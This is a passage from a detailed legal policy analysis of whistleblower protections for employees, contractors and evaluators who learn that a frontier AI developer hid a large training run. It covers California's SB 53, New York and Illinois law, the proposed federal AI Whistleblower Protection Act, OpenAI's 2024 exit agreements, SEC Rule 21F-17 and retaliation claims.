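| | Violation of any law | Catastrophic danger, no violation | Smaller danger, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee of a frontier developer | Yes | Yes | No |
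| Any other employee in California | Yes | No | No |
| Independent contractor | No | No | No |

An undeclared run with nothing else wrong belongs in the last column at best. An engineer might honestly but wrongly believe that California requires companies to declare large runs. Section 1102.5 should still protect an engineer who makes a reasonable mistake about the facts, but protection is much less certain for a mistake about whether the duty exists, since the engineer could have looked it up.

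Neither law clearly protects colleagues who compare notes, though an agency would very much want them to. An operator who shows the scheduler's records to a friend in compliance, so that they can work out together whether something is wrong, has disclosed information to someone who may have no authority to investigate.

### New York and Illinois

An insider who works in New York or Illinois relies mainly on that state's general whistleblower law, and both laws go further than section 1102.5. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* quotes the Illinois test, which protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee does not have to predict 50 casualties. New York's law uses a similar test and also covers independent contractors. LawAI notes that New York's law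 can apply where the harm threatens a single person.

The new AI laws in these states will also create more violations to report when they take effect in January 2027. An engineer in New York could then report a large developer that trains a frontier model there without having filed an identifying statement. A developer that has filed one would usually still break no law by not disclosing a training run.

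Both general laws concern what the worker's own employer does. They give much less protection to someone who sees another company's misconduct, such as a technician at a data center that a developer rents. Most people who build frontier models work in California, so the better standard protects fewer of the people who would need it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AI WPA) would apply nationwide to any employer, regardless of its size or how much AI training it does. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the matter.

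They could report three kinds of problem, or conduct that they reasonably believe amounts to one of them:

1. A violation of federal law, including regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI.
2. A "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
3. A security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

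A hidden run does not fit the first category, because no federal law requires companies to declare training runs. Breaking a state law such as SB 53 does not count either, so as the bill stands, a researcher who reports a breach of California's or New York's safety rules would have no federal protection. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues at the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment argue that the bill should cover state AI laws as well.

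The category would still have some use. A company that lied to federal officials about a run, perhaps while taking part in a voluntary testing program, could be committing a federal crime, and an employee could report that. If Congress or the Commerce Department brought back a duty like the one in Biden's order, the bill would not need amending to protect people who reported breaches, because it covers every federal rule related to AI development.

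The second category resembles SB 53's danger test without the casualty threshold. Federal employees already have protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that about three decades of court decisions have interpreted. The AI WPA also requires that somebody failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues call this requirement unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that it makes the worker establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, to claim that the worker had no protection.

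That may be a little pessimistic, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief in the failure. But employees often don't know what their company has done about a danger. A cluster engineer might learn that a new model can break into computer networks without knowing whether the safety team is preparing a careful response or doing nothing. If the engineer reports at once, the company can say that it was dealing with the problem and that nobody could reasonably have thought otherwise. But the training run may finish while the engineer waits to find out. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this.

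The third category has had less attention, but it could matter a good deal for hidden runs. A company hiding a run might use an unfamiliar rented cluster, where it has weaker control over who can reach the weights. The cluster's operators are among the people most likely to notice that weakness, and they would not need to show a broken law or a danger to anyone's life when reporting it. The category would apply only if the model were comparable to the state of the art, which a run of 2 × 10^26 operations may or may not produce.

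The bill protects people who assist an official investigation, but Gitau and colleagues note that it does not explicitly protect someone who helps a colleague make a disclosure or who refuses an order they believe is unlawful. The operator who shares records with a friend in compliance is therefore no better protected than in California, unless the friend has authority to act on the matter.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI WPA on May 15, 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead the House version. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) listed no action on the Senate bill after the day of its introduction. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

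### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

Supporters of the AI WPA have also tried a faster route through the annual defense authorization act, to which members of Congress attach unrelated proposals because it is almost certain to become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote and credit it with extending protection to contractors, although the AI WPA as introduced already covers contractors.

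The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists a Grassley-Coons amendment as number 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", which means it waits until a senator calls it up. Most such amendments never get a vote. Senators submitted more than 200 amendments to the same bill that day. The Grassley-Coons amendment had not become law by early December 2026.

The third proposal is part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft contains whistleblower protections along with rules on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it borrows from several bipartisan bills, including on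 whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's whistleblower protections as covering employees, so contractors may have less to gain from it than from the AI WPA.

The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper thinks the language could override the frontier developer laws of California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors want a single national standard. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backs the draft, warned in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan mention whistleblower protections among the subjects states have taken up, and argue that the risks cross state lines.

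The federal bills' effect on an insider in California would depend on wording that could still change. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at risk of preemption because it applies only to AI developers. Section 1102.5 covers every industry and would probably survive. But it protects reports of broken laws, so if SB 53's reporting rules were preempted, an engineer could have almost nothing left to report unless new federal duties replaced the state's.

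Congress cannot vote on a discussion draft until a member introduces it as a bill. In July 2026, House members introduced a narrower bill taken from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

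### Four people who know about one run

Suppose a large frontier developer carries out a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and tells no authority. Four people know about it: a cluster engineer at the company, a safety evaluator on its staff, someone at an independent firm that tested the model under an unpaid partnership, and a technician at the cloud provider that rented out the chips.

The table shows whom each of them could tell with legal protection. The California columns distinguish a run that the company only failed to mention from one where it also skipped a risk assessment required by its published framework. The New York and Illinois column applies if the person works there and reasonably believes the model poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. The last column applies if Congress passes the AI WPA and the person reasonably believes the company ignored such a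 danger or left the model open to theft.

| | California: undeclared run only | California: assessment also skipped | New York or Illinois | AI WPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer | Nobody, in most cases | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | A government agency or a supervisor | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
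| Safety evaluator on staff | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate, but only with reason to fear a catastrophe | The same people and any government agency, with no need to fear a catastrophe | A government agency or a supervisor | The same as the engineer |
| Outside evaluator | Nobody | A government agency or own manager, with protection only from the testing firm | Doubtful | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or own manager, with protection only from the testing firm |
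| Cloud technician | Nobody | A government agency or own manager, with protection only from the cloud provider | Doubtful | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or own manager, with protection only from the cloud provider |

The first column shows that California's law does little about a hidden run in itself. The second column looks better, but each person needs reasonable cause to believe that the company skipped the assessment. The safety evaluator would probably know whether it had, the cluster engineer might find out only by asking the evaluator, and the technician would have no way to find out.

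The entries for the two outsiders rest on section 1102.5, which does not require the lawbreaker to be the worker's own employer. California courts have applied it to reports about other people's wrongdoing. The AI WPA's text also covers any violation related to AI development, whoever commits it. So the cloud provider could not lawfully dismiss its technician for reporting a customer. This protection would matter because a provider with one very large customer has an obvious motive to please it.

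Protection from their own employer helps outside evaluators less, because a developer that doesn't employ them can still end their work by withdrawing access to its models. It can also drop the whole testing firm. The AI WPA defines an employer as somebody who pays a worker for work, so it doesn't stop a developer in an unpaid partnership from doing either. If the developer hired an evaluator directly as a paid contractor, the AI WPA would protect the evaluator from the developer too, but California's laws still would not.

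The defense amendment should give the same results as the AI WPA if its terms are as similar as Sayidali and colleagues report. They say that all the pending proposals, including the Great American AI Act, cover only people a company pays, so the outside evaluator would do no better under the draft.

### The argument over narrow scope

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. LawAI's guide, written while the bill was before the legislature, called one version's coverage of contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors "close to ideal". In July 2025 whistleblowers were still one of the bill's main subjects, along with a public computing cluster, according to *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025), prepared for an Assembly committee. By September it had become a transparency bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its approach "very light-touch".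 *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

The word "illusion" seems too strong. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people, from 100 in the earlier version that LawAI described. The legislature also added transparency rules, and every employee in California can report violations of them under section 1102.5. For a cluster engineer, that right is probably more useful than the right to report a catastrophe. Contractors and outside evaluators are plainly worse off under the final law than under the earlier version.

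The loss matters more as developers invite more outsiders to test their models. Gitau and colleagues would extend the AI WPA to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would cover outside evaluators and perhaps some cloud staff. They argue from the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later held that it also protects the employees of a public company's contractors.

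The main reason to keep such laws narrow is to protect trade secrets. LawAI's guide explains that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's weights or training methods under cover of whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publicly disclosing a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees that lawmakers must balance these interests, but thinks the AI WPA covers more people and subjects than SB 53 while still safeguarding employers (Gantt).

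These worries are a good reason to restrict who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to restrict who may make one. A cloud technician who tells the Attorney General about a run reveals no more than a safety evaluator would. LawAI suggests a similar compromise, in which a law could protect reports of many kinds of danger as long as they go to a government office that can keep them secure. This arrangement suits reports about training runs particularly well, because an agency checking whether a company has crossed a threshold needs the number of chips, the dates and the location, but not the weights or code that a competitor would most want.

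Lawmakers also worry about burdening companies. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. That may justify requiring only large developers to run an anonymous channel, since someone has to staff it and write the monthly updates. It does not explain leaving out contractors, because a ban on punishing them burdens only companies that want to do so.

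LawAI makes a better argument for the narrow definition. It argues that the people responsible for safety incidents are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That is probably true of catastrophic danger, where an untrained observer could easily raise a false alarm. But judging the size of a training run takes different knowledge, held by the engineers and operators whom SB 53's definition mostly leaves out.

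## Confidentiality agreements and the rules that override them

Whistleblower laws limit what an employer may do to someone who reports. But most people who build frontier models have signed confidentiality agreements, and an insider may conclude that they would lose their savings by reporting to the government, even if a statute protects them. Some laws make these agreements unenforceable against someone who reports, and others penalize companies for asking employees to sign them. The difference matters because people obey contracts even when no court would enforce them.

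### What insiders sign

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal a company's confidential information. Employees usually sign one when they join, and it tends to cover nearly everything that isn't public, including the number of chips in a training run and its start and end dates. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts. Companies usually ask for this clause in an exit agreement, in which the departing worker also gives up legal claims against the company.

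These promises have force because employees have equity to lose. According to self-reported pay data cited by Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent, or $245,000 to $317,000, is in shares or something similar. Shares normally belong to employees once they "vest", meaning that the employee has worked long enough to earn them. But employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, so the company can threaten to cancel the shares or leave somebody out of the sale.

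Many employers also require workers to agree in advance to arbitration, which sends any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Workers can still report, but a retaliation case stays out of public view, so colleagues may never learn that the whistleblower won. States can do little about this. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a California law against compulsory arbitration agreements because it conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act. SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention arbitration. The AI WPA would bar companies from forcing these claims into arbitration, which is a good argument for a federal statute.

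### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. On May 11 he wrote on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, and that he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. At those valuations, his family would have had $300,000 to $350,000 left.

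Six days later the news site Vox published the terms. People leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Almost everyone had signed, and the ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it.

Vox then obtained the paperwork. Its second article, which North County Cruisers republished, described a letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. After one former employee got a lawyer, the company stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him with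 no obvious way to sell his shares.

Chief executive Sam Altman apologized on May 18. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox found his signature on April 2023 incorporation documents for the company that managed the equity. The documents let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could join a tender offer. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read those clauses.

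On May 23 OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. According to a statement reported by Quartz, it also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from theirs unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed a majority of past employees. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to keep tender offers open to critics, though a spokesperson said former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and the company did not expect this to change.

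The reversal did not change the NDA that employees sign when they join, and Kokotajlo said he was still bound by his. For reports about training runs, this NDA matters more than the non-disparagement agreement, because a former engineer whom OpenAI has released from non-disparagement may publicly call the company reckless but may not reveal how many chips it used last spring.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

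On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not illegal. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

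The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk and to stop using vested equity to punish it. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a culture in which employees could speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Companies were not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

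Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the public allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's newspaper interview was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that the agreements might explain why the group said so little. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because they cannot tell whether an employee is afraid to say more or has nothing more to say.

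The complaint to the SEC followed in July. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a letter of July 1 to the SEC's chair, written for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a release by the law firm representing them, listed four alleged violations in OpenAI's contracts:

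- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement would do the most to protect a hidden training run, because an engineer would need management's permission to report management. Grassley (2024), the senator who later introduced the AI WPA, wrote to Altman on August 1 asking how many times employees had requested such permission since 2023 and whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosures. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA and fine the company for each improper contract. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted.

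Some companies changed their practice without an order. Anthropic said it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June 2024 and would not enforce the old ones. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that recognizes the right to report to government agencies. AIWI cautions that the policy's ban on retaliation may not be legally binding. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot block safety reports. It gave OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. A zero means the company has published no such assurance, and its contracts may be better or worse than the score suggests.

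Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any AI company could still propose the same terms.

### Making the contract unenforceable

A court might well refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime to the government, but Bullock and Arnold think the threat of a lawsuit could deter people even when the company would lose. The AI WPA would remove the doubt about enforcement for the reports it protects, because no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights it creates.

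This helps an employee who has already reported much more than one who is still deciding and has not heard of the bill. The best evidence on this point comes from *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a March report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organizations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that vague or overly strict NDAs discourage reports. They explained that even an unenforceable NDA can do this, because the people who signed it may not know it is unenforceable. Some added that the cost of a lawyer, whom an employee might need to find out, also deters reports.

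These are the opinions of a small group with relevant experience, and GAO did not measure how many reports the contracts prevented. The effect could still be large. In the earlier example of 200 people who know about a hidden run, if contracts deterred half of those who would have reported it, the chance of at least one report would fall from 63 to 39 percent.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, told GAO that some people refused to cooperate with investigations because of an NDA. They also said some NDAs required people to tell the company if law enforcement contacted them, and some witnesses did so before talking to the FTC, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. In an investigation of a training run, that warning could give a company time to relabel jobs in the cluster's records or pick a safer person to answer questions.

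The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, and will not close a case based on a settlement that bars the worker from reporting to the government. Complaints under the AI WPA would also go to the Labor Department, so the same rule would presumably apply. It would cover gag clauses in settlements, but not those in the agreements employees sign when they join or leave a company.

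### Making the contract itself a violation

Securities law goes further. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "impede" a person who wants to contact the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Under the rule's full wording, quoted in the National Law Review, threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, with an exception for some information about a client's legal representation. A contract can break the rule if it would discourage a reasonable reader from contacting the SEC, even if the agency finds no one who stayed silent.

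The SEC's first case under Rule 21F-17, against the engineering company KBR, ended in a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by KKC, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reports, GAO found, including 11 in fiscal 2024, the most in any year since the program began in 2011. The largest penalty was $18 million, against J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024. J.P. Morgan had asked hundreds of clients to sign confidentiality agreements when they received credits or settlements above $1,000, according to Constantine Cannon, another law firm for whistleblowers. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first.

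J.P. Morgan silenced customers, not employees. The same reasoning would apply to an NDA between an AI developer and an outside evaluator or cloud provider, whom California's whistleblower laws leave out. The company does not have to be publicly traded either. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements.

Enforcement continued after the change of administration. On May 22, 2026, the SEC settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made departing senior staff give up any SEC whistleblower award (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026). The fourth allegation against OpenAI described a similar term. Regulatory Oversight called the settlement the first such action under the current chair, Paul Atkins, and a sign of continuity. But one case is weak evidence of how many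 will follow, and Foot Locker settled for only $148,000 (Richman, *Foot Locker Fine Illustrates SEC's Whistleblower Priorities*, 2026), less than a tenth of the equity that Kokotajlo alone stood to lose.

Small fines can still change contracts, because compliance costs almost nothing. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, written for companies, warns that a firm can break the rule unintentionally when its employment lawyers seek the broadest possible release. Adding a sentence that preserves the right to contact the SEC usually fixes the problem, and a large AI company has little reason to resist adding it unless it wants to keep employees silent.

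The SEC's authority to issue Rule 21F-17(a) is less certain than the rule's enforcement record suggests. Bishop questioned it in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, after the agency settled seven cases at once. Congress banned retaliation against SEC whistleblowers but did not expressly ban contracts that impede them. The SEC added that ban under its general power to make rules. A federal court in New York rejected a challenge on this ground in 2021, but few judges have considered the question because nearly all companies settle. Congress could avoid the same doubt over AI by writing the ban into the statute.

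The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, and hiding a training run is a securities violation only if the company deceived investors about it. An AI company could comply by adding an exception to its NDA for the SEC alone, and its engineers would still be bound by the NDA when they talk to a safety regulator.

Gitau and colleagues propose adding a version of the rule to the AI WPA, which would forbid employers from imposing or maintaining any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" by a worker to ban protected reports. Sayidali and colleagues make the same recommendation, arguing that companies keep writing unenforceable NDAs because the NDAs still deter workers from speaking up.

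### Where SB 53 falls

SB 53 is closer to the SEC's approach than to the AI WPA's. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the provision, which says a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making the disclosures SB 53 protects. The developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents disclosures protected by section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. Making such a contract breaks the law whether or not anybody reports.

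SB 53's wording is narrower than the SEC's in one respect, because it bans contracts that "prevent" disclosure, while the SEC's rule uses the word "impede". An agreement that required employees to notify the company after talking to the Attorney General would discourage reports but might not prevent them. A court could treat the two words as equivalent, but a company's lawyers could argue that SB 53 allows such an agreement.

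The larger gap is that the section's contract rules protect only covered employees, so most training engineers and cluster operators must rely on section 1102.5. That section forbids rules and policies that stop employees from reporting violations of the law, but it doesn't mention contracts. SB 53 also doesn't mention former employees. OpenAI gave people 60 days after leaving to sign its exit agreement, and a company that waited until after someone's last day to sign an agreement could claim it was no longer contracting with an employee.

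California's Silenced No More Act, which has applied to every industry since 2022, fills part of this gap. GAO explains that it bars employers from using non-disparagement terms in separation agreements to hide unlawful acts in the workplace, and requires such agreements to state this limit. But an engineer who knows only that a company didn't mention a training run usually doesn't know of any unlawful act.

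| | AI WPA (not yet law) | SEC Rule 21F-17 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law helps | After the worker reports | As soon as somebody imposes the clause | As soon as the company makes the contract |
| Whose contracts | Employees and paid contractors, current or former | Anybody's | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| Reports it keeps open | Breaches of federal law on AI, substantial dangers, security lapses | Securities violations, to the SEC | Any broken law, or a catastrophic danger |
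| Who enforces it | The worker, through a retaliation claim | The SEC, with fines | Mainly the worker, in court |

SB 53 addresses the ignorance that GAO's specialists described by requiring frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights. A developer can either post a notice at work and send an equivalent to remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and get an acknowledgment. An evaluator who signed a frightening NDA in 2024 should therefore learn in 2026 that it cannot block a protected report. A cluster engineer at the same company might see the posted notice but would not have the rights it describes.

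### Trade secrets in a tip

Even if no contract forbids disclosure, a company can sue over stolen trade secrets. Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Chip counts, scheduler logs and a model's size could all qualify.

Since 2016, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It covers disclosures made in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal. The immunity applies to any individual, including contractors, outside evaluators and cloud technicians. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer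 that doesn't can still sue, but can't recover double damages or attorney's fees from a worker it didn't notify.

The immunity is useful but has four important limits.

1. It covers violations of law, not dangers. Someone who gives California the logs of a run that the company had no duty to declare may fall outside it. So may a safety evaluator who reports a catastrophic danger where no law is broken, although SB 53 would still protect that evaluator from retaliation.
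2. It covers claims under trade-secret law. A company could still sue for breach of contract, which a court might reject as contrary to public policy, but only after the whistleblower had paid a lawyer to say so.
3. It does not excuse unlawful access. An engineer who tells an official from memory that 50,000 chips ran for 116 days has taken nothing, while one who breaks into a restricted server to copy the schedule can still face charges.
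4. The whistleblower may have to prove that it applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took boxes of an insurer's documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the outset because the facts did not yet show that he had met the statute's conditions.

It also does not forbid dismissal. This matters particularly in California, because section 1102.5 exempts employers' trade-secret policies and action against employees who violate them. A company could claim that it fired a cluster engineer for revealing the logs, not for reporting a violation. The text of SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so a covered evaluator who handed over the same logs would have a stronger case.

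An insider's exposure to this risk depends on what the tip contains. An official needs the chip count, location and dates for a first check, and these disclose the least. Full logs are much better proof, but they also list unrelated experiments. The numbers of active parameters and training tokens give a better estimate of the training run's operations than the chip count does, but they reveal part of the company's training recipe. An insider who leaves out the weights and code loses no evidence and avoids the most serious accusation.

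### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have a good deal of sensitive information to protect. A rival that knew the number of chips and the start date of a run could guess when a new model was coming and how much the company had invested in it. Logs of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work. The size of a model helps outsiders estimate what it costs to run, and therefore how far the company could cut its prices. Details about a cluster's location and access controls would help anyone planning to steal the model's weights.

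In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which could help another organization replicate a system, from other private information such as internal discussions. The distinction is sensible, but the legal definition of a trade secret is broader than his. For example, a chip count would not help anyone copy a model but might still have value to a competitor.

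Supporters of whistleblower protection reply that reporting information to an official doesn't make it public. Federal employees who leak trade secrets they learned at work face dismissal and up to a year in prison. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips submitted through a lawyer.

Official channels can be breached. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings and stole unpublished earnings reports, which traders then used. A small state office holding the logs of several leading AI developers would be an attractive target. This risk is a reason to collect less and store it securely, for example by having the agency keep only the total number of operations and return the logs. Developers already trust cloud providers and outside evaluators with some of the same information, and chip counts lose much of their commercial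 value once the model is released.

The companies have a stronger case against public disclosure, because nobody can take back a secret once it is published. Hilton and colleagues accepted that employees should use a confidential process first, if an adequate one exists. Gitau and colleagues want the AI WPA to protect people who go public when official reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, unless the information is classified. Neither proposal would cover most undeclared training runs, since an engineer who knows only that a run was large has no specific danger to report.

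## Retaliation: what a worker must prove and what a court can award

A worker can lose her job even if the law protects her report, and she must then win a case to get anything back. Suppose that on day 30 of a hidden 116-day training run, the safety evaluator from the earlier example tells California's Attorney General that her company skipped a risk assessment its published framework required for the run. On day 79 the company dismisses her and eleven colleagues in what it calls a reorganization.

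### Where the case begins

Under SB 53 the evaluator can go straight to state court. Because she reported a violation of law, she can also bring a claim under section 1102.5. She would be wise to do so, because that older law has some advantages over SB 53.

Under the AI WPA, the evaluator would first have to file a complaint with the Labor Department. Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills, describes the procedure as modeled on the one for airline workers. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts how Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, including nuclear power in 1978, airlines in 2000 and finance in 2010. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, the worker may sue in federal court and request a jury trial. If the evaluator complained on the day of her dismissal, she could sue on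 day 259, when the training run would have been over for 143 days.

A worker can sue under the bill only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the airline law allows just 90 days for that complaint. The deadline for suing is much longer. Gitau and colleagues put it at six years after the retaliation or three years after the worker discovers the important facts, whichever is later, with a limit of ten years. According to Congress Docket, the six-year deadline applies to the lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer would file the complaint within 90 days.

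### What the evaluator has to prove

The evaluator must show that her report was protected, that the company knew or suspected she had made it, and that it was a contributing factor in her dismissal. She must prove each of these by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true.

A contributing factor does not have to be the main reason. The company may have had two legitimate reasons for putting her on the list, and she can still meet the test if her report was a third. Timing is often the best evidence, since companies rarely write down that they are punishing somebody. Other evidence includes a sudden drop in performance ratings, or a message in which a manager asks who has been talking to the state.

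It can be harder for the worker to prove that management knew she had made the report. The Attorney General should have kept her name confidential, so she may have no direct evidence that management learned it. If that office asked the company precise questions, she could argue that they led management to guess she was the source. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely but also harder to prove.

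Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation under Section 1102.5 if the employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her report, though the employer can rebut this. The company dismissed the evaluator 49 days after she reported, so the presumption would help her. Neither SB 53's own section nor the AI WPA has such a presumption. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one.

### What the company has to prove

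Once the evaluator has met her burden, the company must show that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the company to show "legitimate, independent reasons" by clear and convincing evidence. The AI WPA uses nearly the same test.

Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable. The law sets no percentage, but the threshold is well above 50 percent. If the jury thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed the evaluator even if she had not made her report, the company loses, though it would have won under the ordinary standard.

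The company's best evidence would be a dismissal list with her name on it, drawn up before day 30. A list from day 60 would be much weaker, especially if the other eleven people worked on a project the company had closed and she did not. It would also help the company to show that it had treated people who had reported nothing the same way.

SB 53 does not protect the evaluator from discipline for unrelated conduct. If the company found that she had copied model weights to a personal laptop, it could probably show that it would have dismissed anyone for that. An insider who wants to keep a strong case therefore has to follow company rules unusually carefully during the months when the company has the most reason to look for a breach.

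### Retaliation without malice

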